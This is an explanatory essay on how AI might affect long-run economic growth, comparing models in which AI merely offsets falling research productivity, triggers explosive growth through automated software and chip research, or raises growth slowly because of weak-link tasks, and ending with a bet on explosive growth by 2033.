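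They also report that if the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas shrinks by 1.6 percent a year. That can't be right, because nothing in the equations destroys old ideas and even a few researchers add new ones. Growth would instead fall towards zero and stay there, which is still enough to support the argument.

These are long-run rates, which the economy approaches slowly. When Almeida and colleagues simulate the path from today, growth rises sharply for about ten years, then declines. General technology is still growing by 2.6 percent a year at the end of the simulation. People living through those decades would see them as a period of faster growth.

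Growth in this model stays finite only if β times θ is greater than λ squared. Otherwise the two technologies speed each other up by more than rising difficulty slows them down. With the chosen values, the product is 1.24, well above the threshold of 0.64. But Almeida and colleagues say they took θ from the semiconductor industry, for which Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.2, not 0.4. With θ at 0.2, the product is 0.62, just below the threshold, and growth keeps rising forever. It rises too slowly to call an explosion, since the growth rate takes roughly 85 years to double at first. Still, the model's conclusion deserves little weight, because halving one uncertain number reverses it.

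The other two models are less informative. In one, AI helps researchers avoid dead ends, and growth rises without limit if the number of researchers grows but collapses if that number falls. In the other, AI helps researchers search and combine older work. Its long-run growth rate is nearly 15 percent a year at the start of the simulation, which suggests a problem with the calibration.

In all three models, human researchers multiply every other input, so without them there is no research, however good the AI. This assumption matters more than any parameter because it leads to the result that population governs growth. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could replace human labour entirely as "science fiction".

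The view that AI will only keep growth from falling was common in January 2024, but it has become much harder to defend. In his San Francisco talk, Jones described giving an OpenAI reasoning model a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard. It returned five pages of equations and the right answer in five minutes. He said the model also makes mistakes, as he and his research assistants do, but he was already wondering whether it would be able to do everything he does within two, five or ten years.

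Another argument for an offset is that AI might make research more wasteful. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests that researchers may, for example, spend more time checking data and supervising machines, and that unreliable results may multiply. The article also cites Klüppel and Knott, who found that past discoveries still make new ones easier but that researchers increasingly get in one another's way. They put λ at −0.1. Taken literally, this means that doubling the research workforce would cut the flow of new ideas by 7 percent, so adding millions of AI researchers would also reduce it.

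That number is unlikely to be a fixed feature of research. Klüppel and Knott themselves suspect that firms have become worse at organising research and have outsourced too much of it to universities. If they are right, the waste comes from poor management, and automated researchers would not necessarily repeat it.

### Too much capacity for a mere offset

Offsetting falling research productivity requires total research effort to grow by about 3 percent a year. AI capacity is growing much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of copies of an equally capable model that a given amount of computing power could run was growing about tenfold a year. Together, these estimates imply that the number of AI researchers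 of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year, before counting any improvement in their ability.

Suppose AI contributes 1 percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year. It would reach a quarter of the human total after one year and about six times the human total after two. If it only doubled every year, it would still overtake the human total within seven years, compared with about 34 years on the offset path.

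Such trends can't last long. MacAskill and Moorhouse think developers can make the largest training runs roughly 10,000 times bigger before they run into power shortages and other limits, probably within a decade. But even a short-lived trend could do more than offset falling research productivity. For TFP growth to stay at 1 percent over the next 50 years, effective research effort can rise only 4.6-fold in total. Even a one-time thousandfold rise would eventually make TFP about nine times as high, an increase that would take more than two centuries at 1 percent growth.

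For this view to hold, almost all the new capacity must fail to produce research progress. Something similar has happened before. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but as Jones observes, nobody is 100 million times more productive. The usual explanation is that weak links, necessary tasks that machines cannot yet speed up, held back the gains. But weak links can slow growth without holding it at 2 percent. In a model with many weak links, Jones and Tonetti find that automation still makes growth accelerate, though very slowly. In the May 2026 version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth rises slowly from 2 percent even when Jones treats AI as only a continuation of past automation.

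For AI to exactly offset falling research productivity, its contribution to the growth of research effort must be limited to about two percentage points, which keeps TFP growth near 1 percent. If AI adds nothing, TFP growth falls to 0.3 percent, and if it adds ten points, TFP growth rises to about 3.5 percent.

### Is steady growth a coincidence?

The same objection applies to past technologies. Electricity, engines and semiconductors had little in common, so it would be strange if the effect of each had been exactly large enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Electricity could have permanently raised growth to 4 percent, or its effect could have been too small to keep growth from falling to 1 percent.

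The reply is that most inventions raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate, so they don't have to match the fall in research productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Better lighting made workers more productive and prevented accidents, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once every workplace had electric light, the extra growth ended, but productivity stayed higher. A larger invention would have raised productivity by more, but the extra growth would still have ended.

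Rising difficulty also slows growth again after a boost, as in the example of a tenfold jump in research effort. After a lull in discovery, growth recovers if research effort has kept growing, because researchers face easier problems than they would have if technology had kept up. The long-run growth rate therefore doesn't depend on the size of any one invention.

General-purpose technologies spread so slowly that they make it even harder to tell whether a new technology raises growth or only keeps it from falling. Factory owners first used the electric dynamo to replace the steam-driven belts that ran their machines, and later found that electric motors let them rearrange the whole factory. Baily and colleagues describe such a technology as a series of overlapping light bulbs. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so one could still be adding to growth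 when the next arrived. Growth in an economy with a few such technologies could therefore look quite smooth.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully explain why growth was so steady. Growth falls back to the rate that research effort can sustain, which by Jones's accounting is about 0.3 percent when only population growth is left. It was 2 percent because schooling, employment, better use of talent and a rising research share happened to add up to about the same total decade after decade. The model doesn't explain why they did, so some of the coincidence remains. The straight line may also hide real changes. Callum Jones and colleagues found that the annual gain in TFP more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, which suggests that electricity did more than keep growth from falling.

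The reply also applies only to one-time gains. Baily and colleagues distinguish the light bulb from the microscope, which made research more efficient, and they find evidence that generative AI belongs with the microscope as well as the dynamo. They expect inventions of this kind to raise productivity growth for a sustained period. In Jones's equation, a single improvement in research tools still has only a level effect, because it multiplies effort once. But if the tools keep getting better, effective effort keeps growing and the boost to growth does not fade. If AI did nearly all research and its capacity grew by a modest 10 percent a year, TFP would grow by about 3.2 percent a year for as long as that continued.

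AI is therefore unlikely to keep growth steady indefinitely by only offsetting falling research productivity. If AI is a one-off gain like the light bulb, it can keep growth from falling for some decades, and Jones suggests perhaps 50 years. Growth then falls to whatever rate human researchers and the next invention can support. If AI capacity keeps expanding and is used for research, there's no particular reason for growth to stop at 2 percent.

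The view is most plausible if AI remains a tool and people still do some indispensable part of every project. Research effort would then grow somewhat faster than the workforce, depending on how much the tool improves, and growth near 2 percent would be a reasonable guess. If AI can do the whole job, the view needs evidence of a limit strict enough to waste nearly all of the new research capacity. The long decline in research productivity isn't such evidence, because the growth calculation already accounts for it with a β of 3.1. The decline does imply that growth would be lower without AI. If the American economy is still growing by 2 percent a year in 2050, AI may have prevented most of a slowdown to well below 1 percent.

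## The view that automated research will make growth explosive

For most of history, higher output produced more people. Better farming fed larger populations, larger populations included more inventors, and their inventions raised output again. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Michael Kremer in which this loop explains why the world's population grew increasingly fast over a million years. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

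That date has passed. The loop had broken long before, when families began to have fewer children as they got richer, so higher output no longer meant more inventors. The argument for explosive growth is that AI would repair the loop. If computers could do research, research effort could grow with the economy instead of with the population.

### More output, more research

Suppose machines do all research, and doubling technology doubles output. After a doubling, the economy can afford twice as many machine researchers, but the remaining problems are harder. If β is 0.5, the extra research effort more than makes up for the added difficulty, and growth is about 40 percent faster than before the doubling. If β is 3.1, the extra effort makes up for only a small part of the added difficulty, so growth slows. If β is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays the same.

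This is an economic feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research. AI research can also create a technological feedback loop. When AI improves its own software or designs a faster chip, the same spending buys more AI work, even if the economy hasn't grown. The economic loop can even run inside a single company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI developer with a better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips for training the next one.

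A feedback loop makes growth explosive only if each round produces more than the one before. Better computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent.

### The condition for an explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) worked out how much machines would have to do. They started with the case where machines do all the work in production, so that growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and, with better technology, triple them in the next. Growth would keep rising as long as technology improved, although output would still be finite on any given date.

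If machines did all the research instead, and β were below 1, output in the model would become infinite in finite time, even if people still did all the work in production.

Their more surprising result is that growth can explode without full automation of anything. Suppose machines do a fixed share of the tasks in production and a fixed share of the tasks in research. If better technology raises output one for one, growth explodes when:

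**automated share of research ÷ (β × labour's share of production) > 1**

Jones (2026) explains the intuition in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* and credits it to a chatbot. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output, the economy reinvests part of the increase in machines, and those machines raise output further. If labour's share is 60 percent, output and the stock of machines end up about 1.7 percent higher. The additional machines then do more research, which improves technology again by an amount that depends on the automated share of research and on β. If this second improvement exceeds 1 percent, each round is larger than the last and growth becomes explosive.

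Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the 2019 chapter's proof, without changing the condition itself. In December 2025, Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a much neater proof of the same condition, one he wished he had thought of in 2017.

The condition is hard to meet with the historical figures. If labour's share is 60 percent and β is 3.1, fully automated research scores only 0.54. To meet the condition, machines would also have to take over nearly half of the work that people now do in production. Aghion and colleagues illustrate their result with an economy in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research. That economy scores 2, but its β is only 0.5.

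### Would automating research be enough?

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimates to calculate that automating research alone would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from about 0.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

The transition could still be dramatic. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. In theory, growth would jump and then subside, as in the earlier example of a tenfold increase in effort. But during the burst, researchers might learn how to automate production too, so Trammell and Korinek expect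 the boost from automated research to be permanent in practice.

They also see reasons why the historical figures might understate what automated research could do. Hiring more people only adds separate brains, which communicate slowly, but spending on AI could buy larger systems that consider more ideas at once, so duplication might be less of a problem. Copying a model also avoids the fall in talent that comes with hiring more researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for that fall raises the ratio of λ to β from about one third to three fifths. The ratio would still have to exceed 1 for automated research to cause an explosion while people remained indispensable in production, at least in the simplest version of the model.

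Other models allow less growth. In one that Trammell and Korinek review, research requires experiments that must be done in sequence, so growth approaches a fixed maximum no matter how many researchers there are. In another, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that no inventor keeps a monopoly long enough to recover the cost of research. Aghion and colleagues show that AI could even reduce growth in this way. In their example, machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second, and faster machines make the human step less profitable. This objection seems weaker if AI also makes the whole process much cheaper, because firms can then recover their costs sooner. Governments also fund research that earns no profit.

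A limited supply of experience may be a bigger problem. Much useful knowledge comes from making and selling things, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a very large number of virtual Einsteins would eventually run short of this experience. Research would then speed up only as fast as the economy generated new information.

But all these calculations use one β for research in general. The β for chip research is 0.2, and AI runs on chips. If chip research were the only kind that mattered, growth could easily explode.

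### Software, chips and everything else

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into three sectors. Software research makes AI more efficient, chip research improves computing hardware, and the third sector covers all other technology. A fourth part of the economy produces goods and services.

AI can do some of the work in all four. The amount of AI work available depends on how many chips the economy has, how good they are, and how efficiently the software uses them. An improvement in any of these three helps every sector. A faster chip, for instance, increases the AI work available for software research, drug research and accounting, as well as for designing the next chip. Economists call such benefits spillovers.

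Whether growth explodes depends on how much additional AI work a 1 percent increase in AI work eventually creates.

In software research, a 1 percent increase in AI work eventually makes software more efficient by a percentage equal to the automated share of the research divided by β. If AI does half of the research and β is 1, the gain is 0.5 percent, which is equivalent to having 0.5 percent more AI work. The same calculation applies to chip research, and the two sectors form the technological loop.

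The other two form the economic loop, because they create more AI work only by raising output, some of which pays for additional chips. AI work in production raises output directly, in proportion to the share of tasks that AI does. Other research raises output by improving technology in general, and the economy then reinvests some of the gain in buildings and machinery. That reinvestment enlarges the effect, so labour's share of income appears in the condition. Growth explodes if the four contributions add up to more than 1:

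**(software ÷ β of software) + (chips ÷ β of chips) + (other research ÷ (β of other research × labour's share of income)) + production > 1**

Each name stands for the share of the sector's human tasks that AI has taken over. The last two terms alone restate Aghion and colleagues' condition, with AI's share of production as a separate term. Davidson and colleagues add the technological loop through software and chips.

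They use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the rest of the economy. With labour's share at 60 percent, fully automating each sector would contribute the following amounts.

| Sector | β | Contribution if AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1.0 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| Production | – | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to about 7.5, so AI has to do only 13 percent of the research in every sector for the total to reach 1. If it works only on software and chips, it has to do 17 percent of that research, and if it works only on chips, 20 percent.

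Fully automating software research is enough by itself to put the economy exactly on the threshold. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of AI research but makes the next doubling twice as hard, so software would keep improving at a constant rate. More or better chips would make it improve faster. Fully automating production also contributes exactly 1, the threshold value. That fits Trammell and Korinek's finding that once machines can do all the work in production, even a modest amount of automated research makes growth explosive, whatever the value of β.

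Growth would rise well before AI reached the 13 percent threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. The effect increases steeply because, as more tasks are automated, each round of the feedback loop retains a larger share of the previous round's gain, until at 13 percent it retains all of it.

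### How much depends on chips

Chip research accounts for about two thirds of the total of 7.5, so the 13 percent threshold depends heavily on one estimate. The table shows how the thresholds would change if β for chips were 1, the same as for software. The right-hand column is calculated here from the formula, not taken from Davidson and colleagues.

| Where AI does the work | Share needed with β for chips at 0.2 | Share needed with β for chips at 1 |
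|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% | 28% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 50% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |

If β for chips is 1, the economy-wide threshold more than doubles, to about 28 percent. The other values matter much less. Raising β for software from 1 to 1.5 would raise the threshold only from 13 to 14 percent. Even the economy's β, which has long been disputed, has little effect here. The value of 1 that Callum Jones and colleagues favour would lower the threshold to about 12 percent.

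The historical estimate for chips is fairly solid. Bloom and colleagues' narrower and broader counts of chip research put it between roughly 0.14 and 0.22. It is harder to know whether the estimate applies to what AI would do. Trammell and Korinek note that it assumes the chip industry got no help from research in other industries. If advances in optics or chemistry made chip research easier, the record overstates what chip researchers could achieve alone.

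The next doublings may also be harder than the last 21. If engineers are approaching physical limits, β could be 1, and each doubling would halve research productivity instead of cutting it by about 13 percent. Growth could still explode, but only if AI did more than a quarter of the work throughout the economy.

### Six years to infinity

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector. Within six years, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite.

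In the condition for explosive growth, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add about 0.33, so the total is well above the threshold of 1. The total would still be 1.13 if β for chips were 1, but if β for software were 1.5, it would be 0.99 and growth would not explode. The simulation therefore depends mostly on the estimate for software, while the 13 percent threshold depends mostly on the estimate for chips.

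The software estimate could also be too pessimistic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on estimates for three areas of AI research that imply a β of about 0.5 to 0.8. At those values, fully automating software research would cause an explosion in AI progress even without any contribution from chips or the wider economy. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it, but they describe the uncertainty as substantial. Davidson and Korinek are among the paper's many authors, so it isn't a fully independent check.

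A feedback loop strong enough to pass the threshold for explosive growth can still take a long time to produce it. Aghion and colleagues solve a simple case in which technology improves itself. Suppose each 1 percent improvement raises the growth rate by a third of a percent, so 2 percent growth becomes 2.007 percent. Technology then reaches infinity in 150 years if it starts out growing by 2 percent a year, and in less than three years if it starts out tripling every year.

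AI software has improved at about the faster of those rates. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by two thirds a year since 2012. This rapid improvement is probably why growth explodes so soon in their simulation. An economy that crossed the threshold mainly by automating shops and offices would have to wait for ordinary economic growth to pay for more chips.

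A loop that only just exceeds the threshold also takes much longer to explode. If each 1 percent improvement raised the growth rate by only 0.05 percent, an economy growing by 2 percent a year would need 1,000 years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy near the threshold might take many decades. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds that a simple growth law of this kind, like the 1960 curve that gave an exact day, produces a single date with no measure of its uncertainty.

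### What the low thresholds assume

All these results, including the six-year simulation, come from a version of the model without weak links. Davidson and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in AI work always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes in comparison. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks, each thousandfold increase in AI work raises output about 2.5-fold.

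At the opposite extreme, people and machines would have to do every task in fixed proportions. Unlimited AI would then only free people to work on the other 87 percent of tasks, for a one-time rise in output of about 15 percent. The real economy probably lies in between, and a threshold of 13 percent means little unless we know where.

Past automation also gives a reason to doubt the assumption, which Davidson and colleagues took from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. According to Aghion and colleagues, Zeira's model predicts that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as machines take over more tasks. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth and capital's share stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, which weak links would help explain.

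Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links are important. In a version of the model that includes them, growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

Natural resources are a less immediate limit. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent and calculate that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy the Earth receives from sunlight. They expect resources to stop explosive growth eventually, but only after growth has accelerated for a substantial period.

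### From AI progress to economic growth

Economic growth may not explode even if AI progress does. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit in an economy that still needs physical work. More intelligence makes little direct difference to output, because the physical work still has to be done. Growth would explode only if the AI also made physical work more productive, for example by inventing better robots.

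Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI could become very good at improving AI software, where a program can quickly check whether a change has worked, without becoming equally good at the jobs that make up most of the economy. Progress on AI research benchmarks would then speed up, but economic growth would not.

They also expect some accelerations to be temporary. If a piece of software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. And if AI improves one part of the training process but not another, the unimproved part eventually limits the speed of the whole process. An economist who measured the loop during a temporary acceleration could find that it exceeded the threshold and still be wrong about the long run.

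Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the loop's current strength. They measure AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

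By that estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the gain per point has been increasing. The true threshold may be somewhat lower than 15 percent, because the calculation leaves out the slower feedback loop through the wider economy and includes only the one through AI research. The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' own reports, which are weak evidence. Companies could measure it directly, but they have published few of the figures required.

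## The view that growth will rise, but slowly

The low thresholds for explosive growth all depend on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If it can't, growth may still rise, but much more slowly. For example, a restaurant with an infinitely fast dishwasher still needs somebody to cook, so it serves only a few more meals than before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of the American economy, fit it to data since 1950 and use it to project future growth. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere start improving as fast as computers have, growth explodes, but only after about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti warn that these figures, from their March 2026 draft, may change.

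### Tasks as weak links

In the model, producing anything takes many tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But one task can't easily stand in for another, just as extra dishwashing can't stand in for cooking. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily it can. Leaving aside that some tasks matter more than others, output is:

**output = (task₁^((σ−1)/σ) + task₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))**

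When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task, so any task that improves slowly is a weak link. For example, when σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/output = 1/task₁ + 1/task₂ + …. If there are only two tasks and the economy completes 2 units of each, output is 1. If machines then become infinitely good at the first task, output doubles to 2 and stays there until someone gets better at the second.

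Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes weak links even more restrictive. If σ were 1, as in the models that produce the low thresholds, infinite productivity in one task would make output infinite.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

How much of past growth came from automation depends on what one counts. A farmer switches from threshing by hand to using a combine harvester at the point where the two cost the same, so he gains nothing on the day he switches. The gain comes afterwards, because harvesters keep improving and hand threshers don't. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth into two parts:

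**TFP growth = improvement in people and other sources + machines' share of income × machines' lead**

The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, and machines and other capital received 35 percent of income on average. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let the workforce concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, that concentration alone would have raised labour's productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. Labour's measured productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, so people's own improvement and all other sources together lowered it by about 0.1 percent a year, and the lead must have been about 3.6 percentage points. In each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also studied, the lead was more than 3 points,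 and in computers it was 9.5.

The measured improvement in people is small partly because the official figures already take out the gains from schooling. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950.

The estimates are minimums if machines tend to take over the tasks on which people are least productive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find it easy to do things that are hard for people, such as chess and complex calculation, but struggle with walking and handling objects, which people do easily.

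They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. They estimate that the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth. Machines would have become extremely good at the one-third of tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. If this is right, AI will do much for growth only if it takes over new work, rather than just getting better at work that computers already do.

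No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For motor vehicles, they asked it to list 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017. They estimate that the share of automated tasks across private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

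The March draft includes checks with other values of σ and with an automation rate half as fast as the one from ChatGPT. All the figures are minimums.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost without new automation after 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | – |

A loss of more than 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen. The main finding holds if σ changes, but not if the ChatGPT data contain a large error. With half the automation rate, the minimum lead is close to zero, which is no evidence that machines had a lead. An error of that size is plausible because the lists contain only tasks that already existed in 1950. They leave out work that people have taken on since, such as repairing computers, so they may exaggerate how quickly human work has shrunk. It would still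 be surprising if machines had not improved faster than people, but nobody knows by how much, and the estimate for private business fell from 5 points in January to 3.6 in March.

### If AI did some tasks infinitely well

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

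**(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and infinitely productive software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent. In a larger example, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does everything a remote worker could do on a computer, and that such work is half of all labour. Labour earns two thirds of GDP, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, output rises by about 19 percent (the March draft has 18).

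The next table applies the formula to both examples and to an economy in which AI does 95 percent of everything infinitely well. Each figure is the number by which output is multiplied.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

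The value of σ hardly matters while AI does a small part of the work, and matters enormously once it does most of it.

The formula behind these examples also holds everything else fixed, so the programmers and accountants whose work AI had taken over would stop working. If they instead moved to the remaining human tasks and were just as productive there, those tasks would have twice as many workers, and the gain would be 48 percent instead of 19. If firms then invested until the capital stock had grown as much as output, output would be about 2.7 times as high. Jones and Tonetti do not give these figures, which follow from the same production function with σ still at 0.3.

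In practice, few accountants would make equally good electricians, and building that much capital would take years. But the 19 percent is the gain before anyone adjusts, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast, whereas the simulations let workers move and capital accumulate.

### Slow growth at first, then very fast growth

The full model adds research, which receives a fixed share of output and produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They assume that research gets harder about as fast as Bloom and colleagues found, with a β of 3.

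Nobody knows whether people will always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. So they simulate three futures. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth climbs towards 19 percent a year.

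For the next 75 years, though, the three paths are indistinguishable if AI continues past patterns. Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. The 13 percent figure was 19 percent in the January draft.

Jones and Tonetti's model predicts that growth will rise slowly, yet its long-run growth rate is 19 percent. That rate depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which they estimate at 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth explodes. Long-run growth equals the population growth rate, which they set at 1 percent, times 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19. If the strength were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9 percent. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, their rough formula gives a strength of about 1.3, and growth explodes. The prediction for the coming decades is much more robust than the one for the long run, because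 an economy this close to the threshold behaves much the same for a very long time whichever side it is on.

Even the slow early acceleration may not all come from automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that something other than people or machines has reduced growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year since 1950, perhaps because the economy has become worse at putting resources to their best use. In their simulations, this drag slowly fades to zero, which could explain much of the rise in growth, since growth increases by only half a percentage point by 2075.

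The other set of simulations treats AI as a break with the past. Machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. American growth did not jump to 4.2 percent in 2020, so the dates are best read as years since the break began, with 2020 as year zero.

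In slides from May 2026, Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and gives a growth rate of 13 percent, up from nearly 10 percent in the March draft. His figures for a continuation of past trends are only about a tenth of a percentage point higher in the slides than in the draft.

### How quickly AI takes over human work

Jones and Tonetti's equations also show what faster growth would require. As long as capital's share of income stays roughly constant and the drag has gone:

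**growth of income per person ≈ people's own improvement + (share of remaining human tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ))**

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year and σ is 0.3, this gives the following rates.

| Growth of income per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8% | 40 years |
| 5% | 3.2% | 22 years |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10 years |
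| 15% | 10.2% | 7 years |

The first row is close to the pace of automation since 1950. Growth was nearer 2 percent than 3 largely because of the drag.

Double-digit growth is therefore possible even with very restrictive weak links, if machines take over half of the remaining human work every ten years. An AI that learned to do all remote work within a decade would meet that condition, provided the displaced workers found other useful work and investment kept up. A higher σ would make double-digit growth only somewhat easier to reach. At 0.5, growth of 10 percent would still require the remaining human work to halve about every 15 years. The forecast of a slow rise depends mostly on automation not speeding up very much.

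Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations that seem to contradict this view. In its GATE model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Epoch AI was surprised that this happened so early. The same arithmetic helps explain the result. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating 30 percent of the remaining human tasks eventually raises income by about two thirds. Spread over 20 years, roughly the historical pace, that gain is unremarkable. If it took three years, growth would be nearly 20 percent a year, then slow down unless AI kept taking over new tasks at the same speed.

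### A forecast of 4 to 5 percent, and a bet

Many people in the AI industry expect that kind of speed. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the economy could grow by 30 percent a year or more in the following ten years. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy to double more than once in the 2030s.

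The economists Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively and expect this to continue. They still think growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, because new abilities take a long and unpredictable time to affect GDP. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in a scenario that Anthropic labels "extreme".

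A baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is slow compared with the predictions that Moll and Imas reject, but at 4.5 percent income doubles in about 16 years, rather than the 35 it takes at the historical rate. In the table above, 4.5 percent growth would require human tasks to halve roughly every 25 years. The baseline is also well above Jones and Tonetti's figure for a continuation of past patterns, so anyone who accepts it already expects AI to break with those patterns.

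Moll and Andrew Ho have bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they will pay William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $240,000 if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they collect $60,000. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't qualify. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

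At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side therefore probably puts the chance above 20 percent and Moll's side below it, but the terms don't show by how much. MacAskill could take the bet even if he thought explosive growth was unlikely.

A win for Moll would not confirm his baseline, because he would win whether growth stayed at 2 percent or reached 14 percent, nearly three times the baseline's upper end. Even Jones and Tonetti's "Moore's Law Everywhere" simulation doesn't produce 15 percent growth by 2033.

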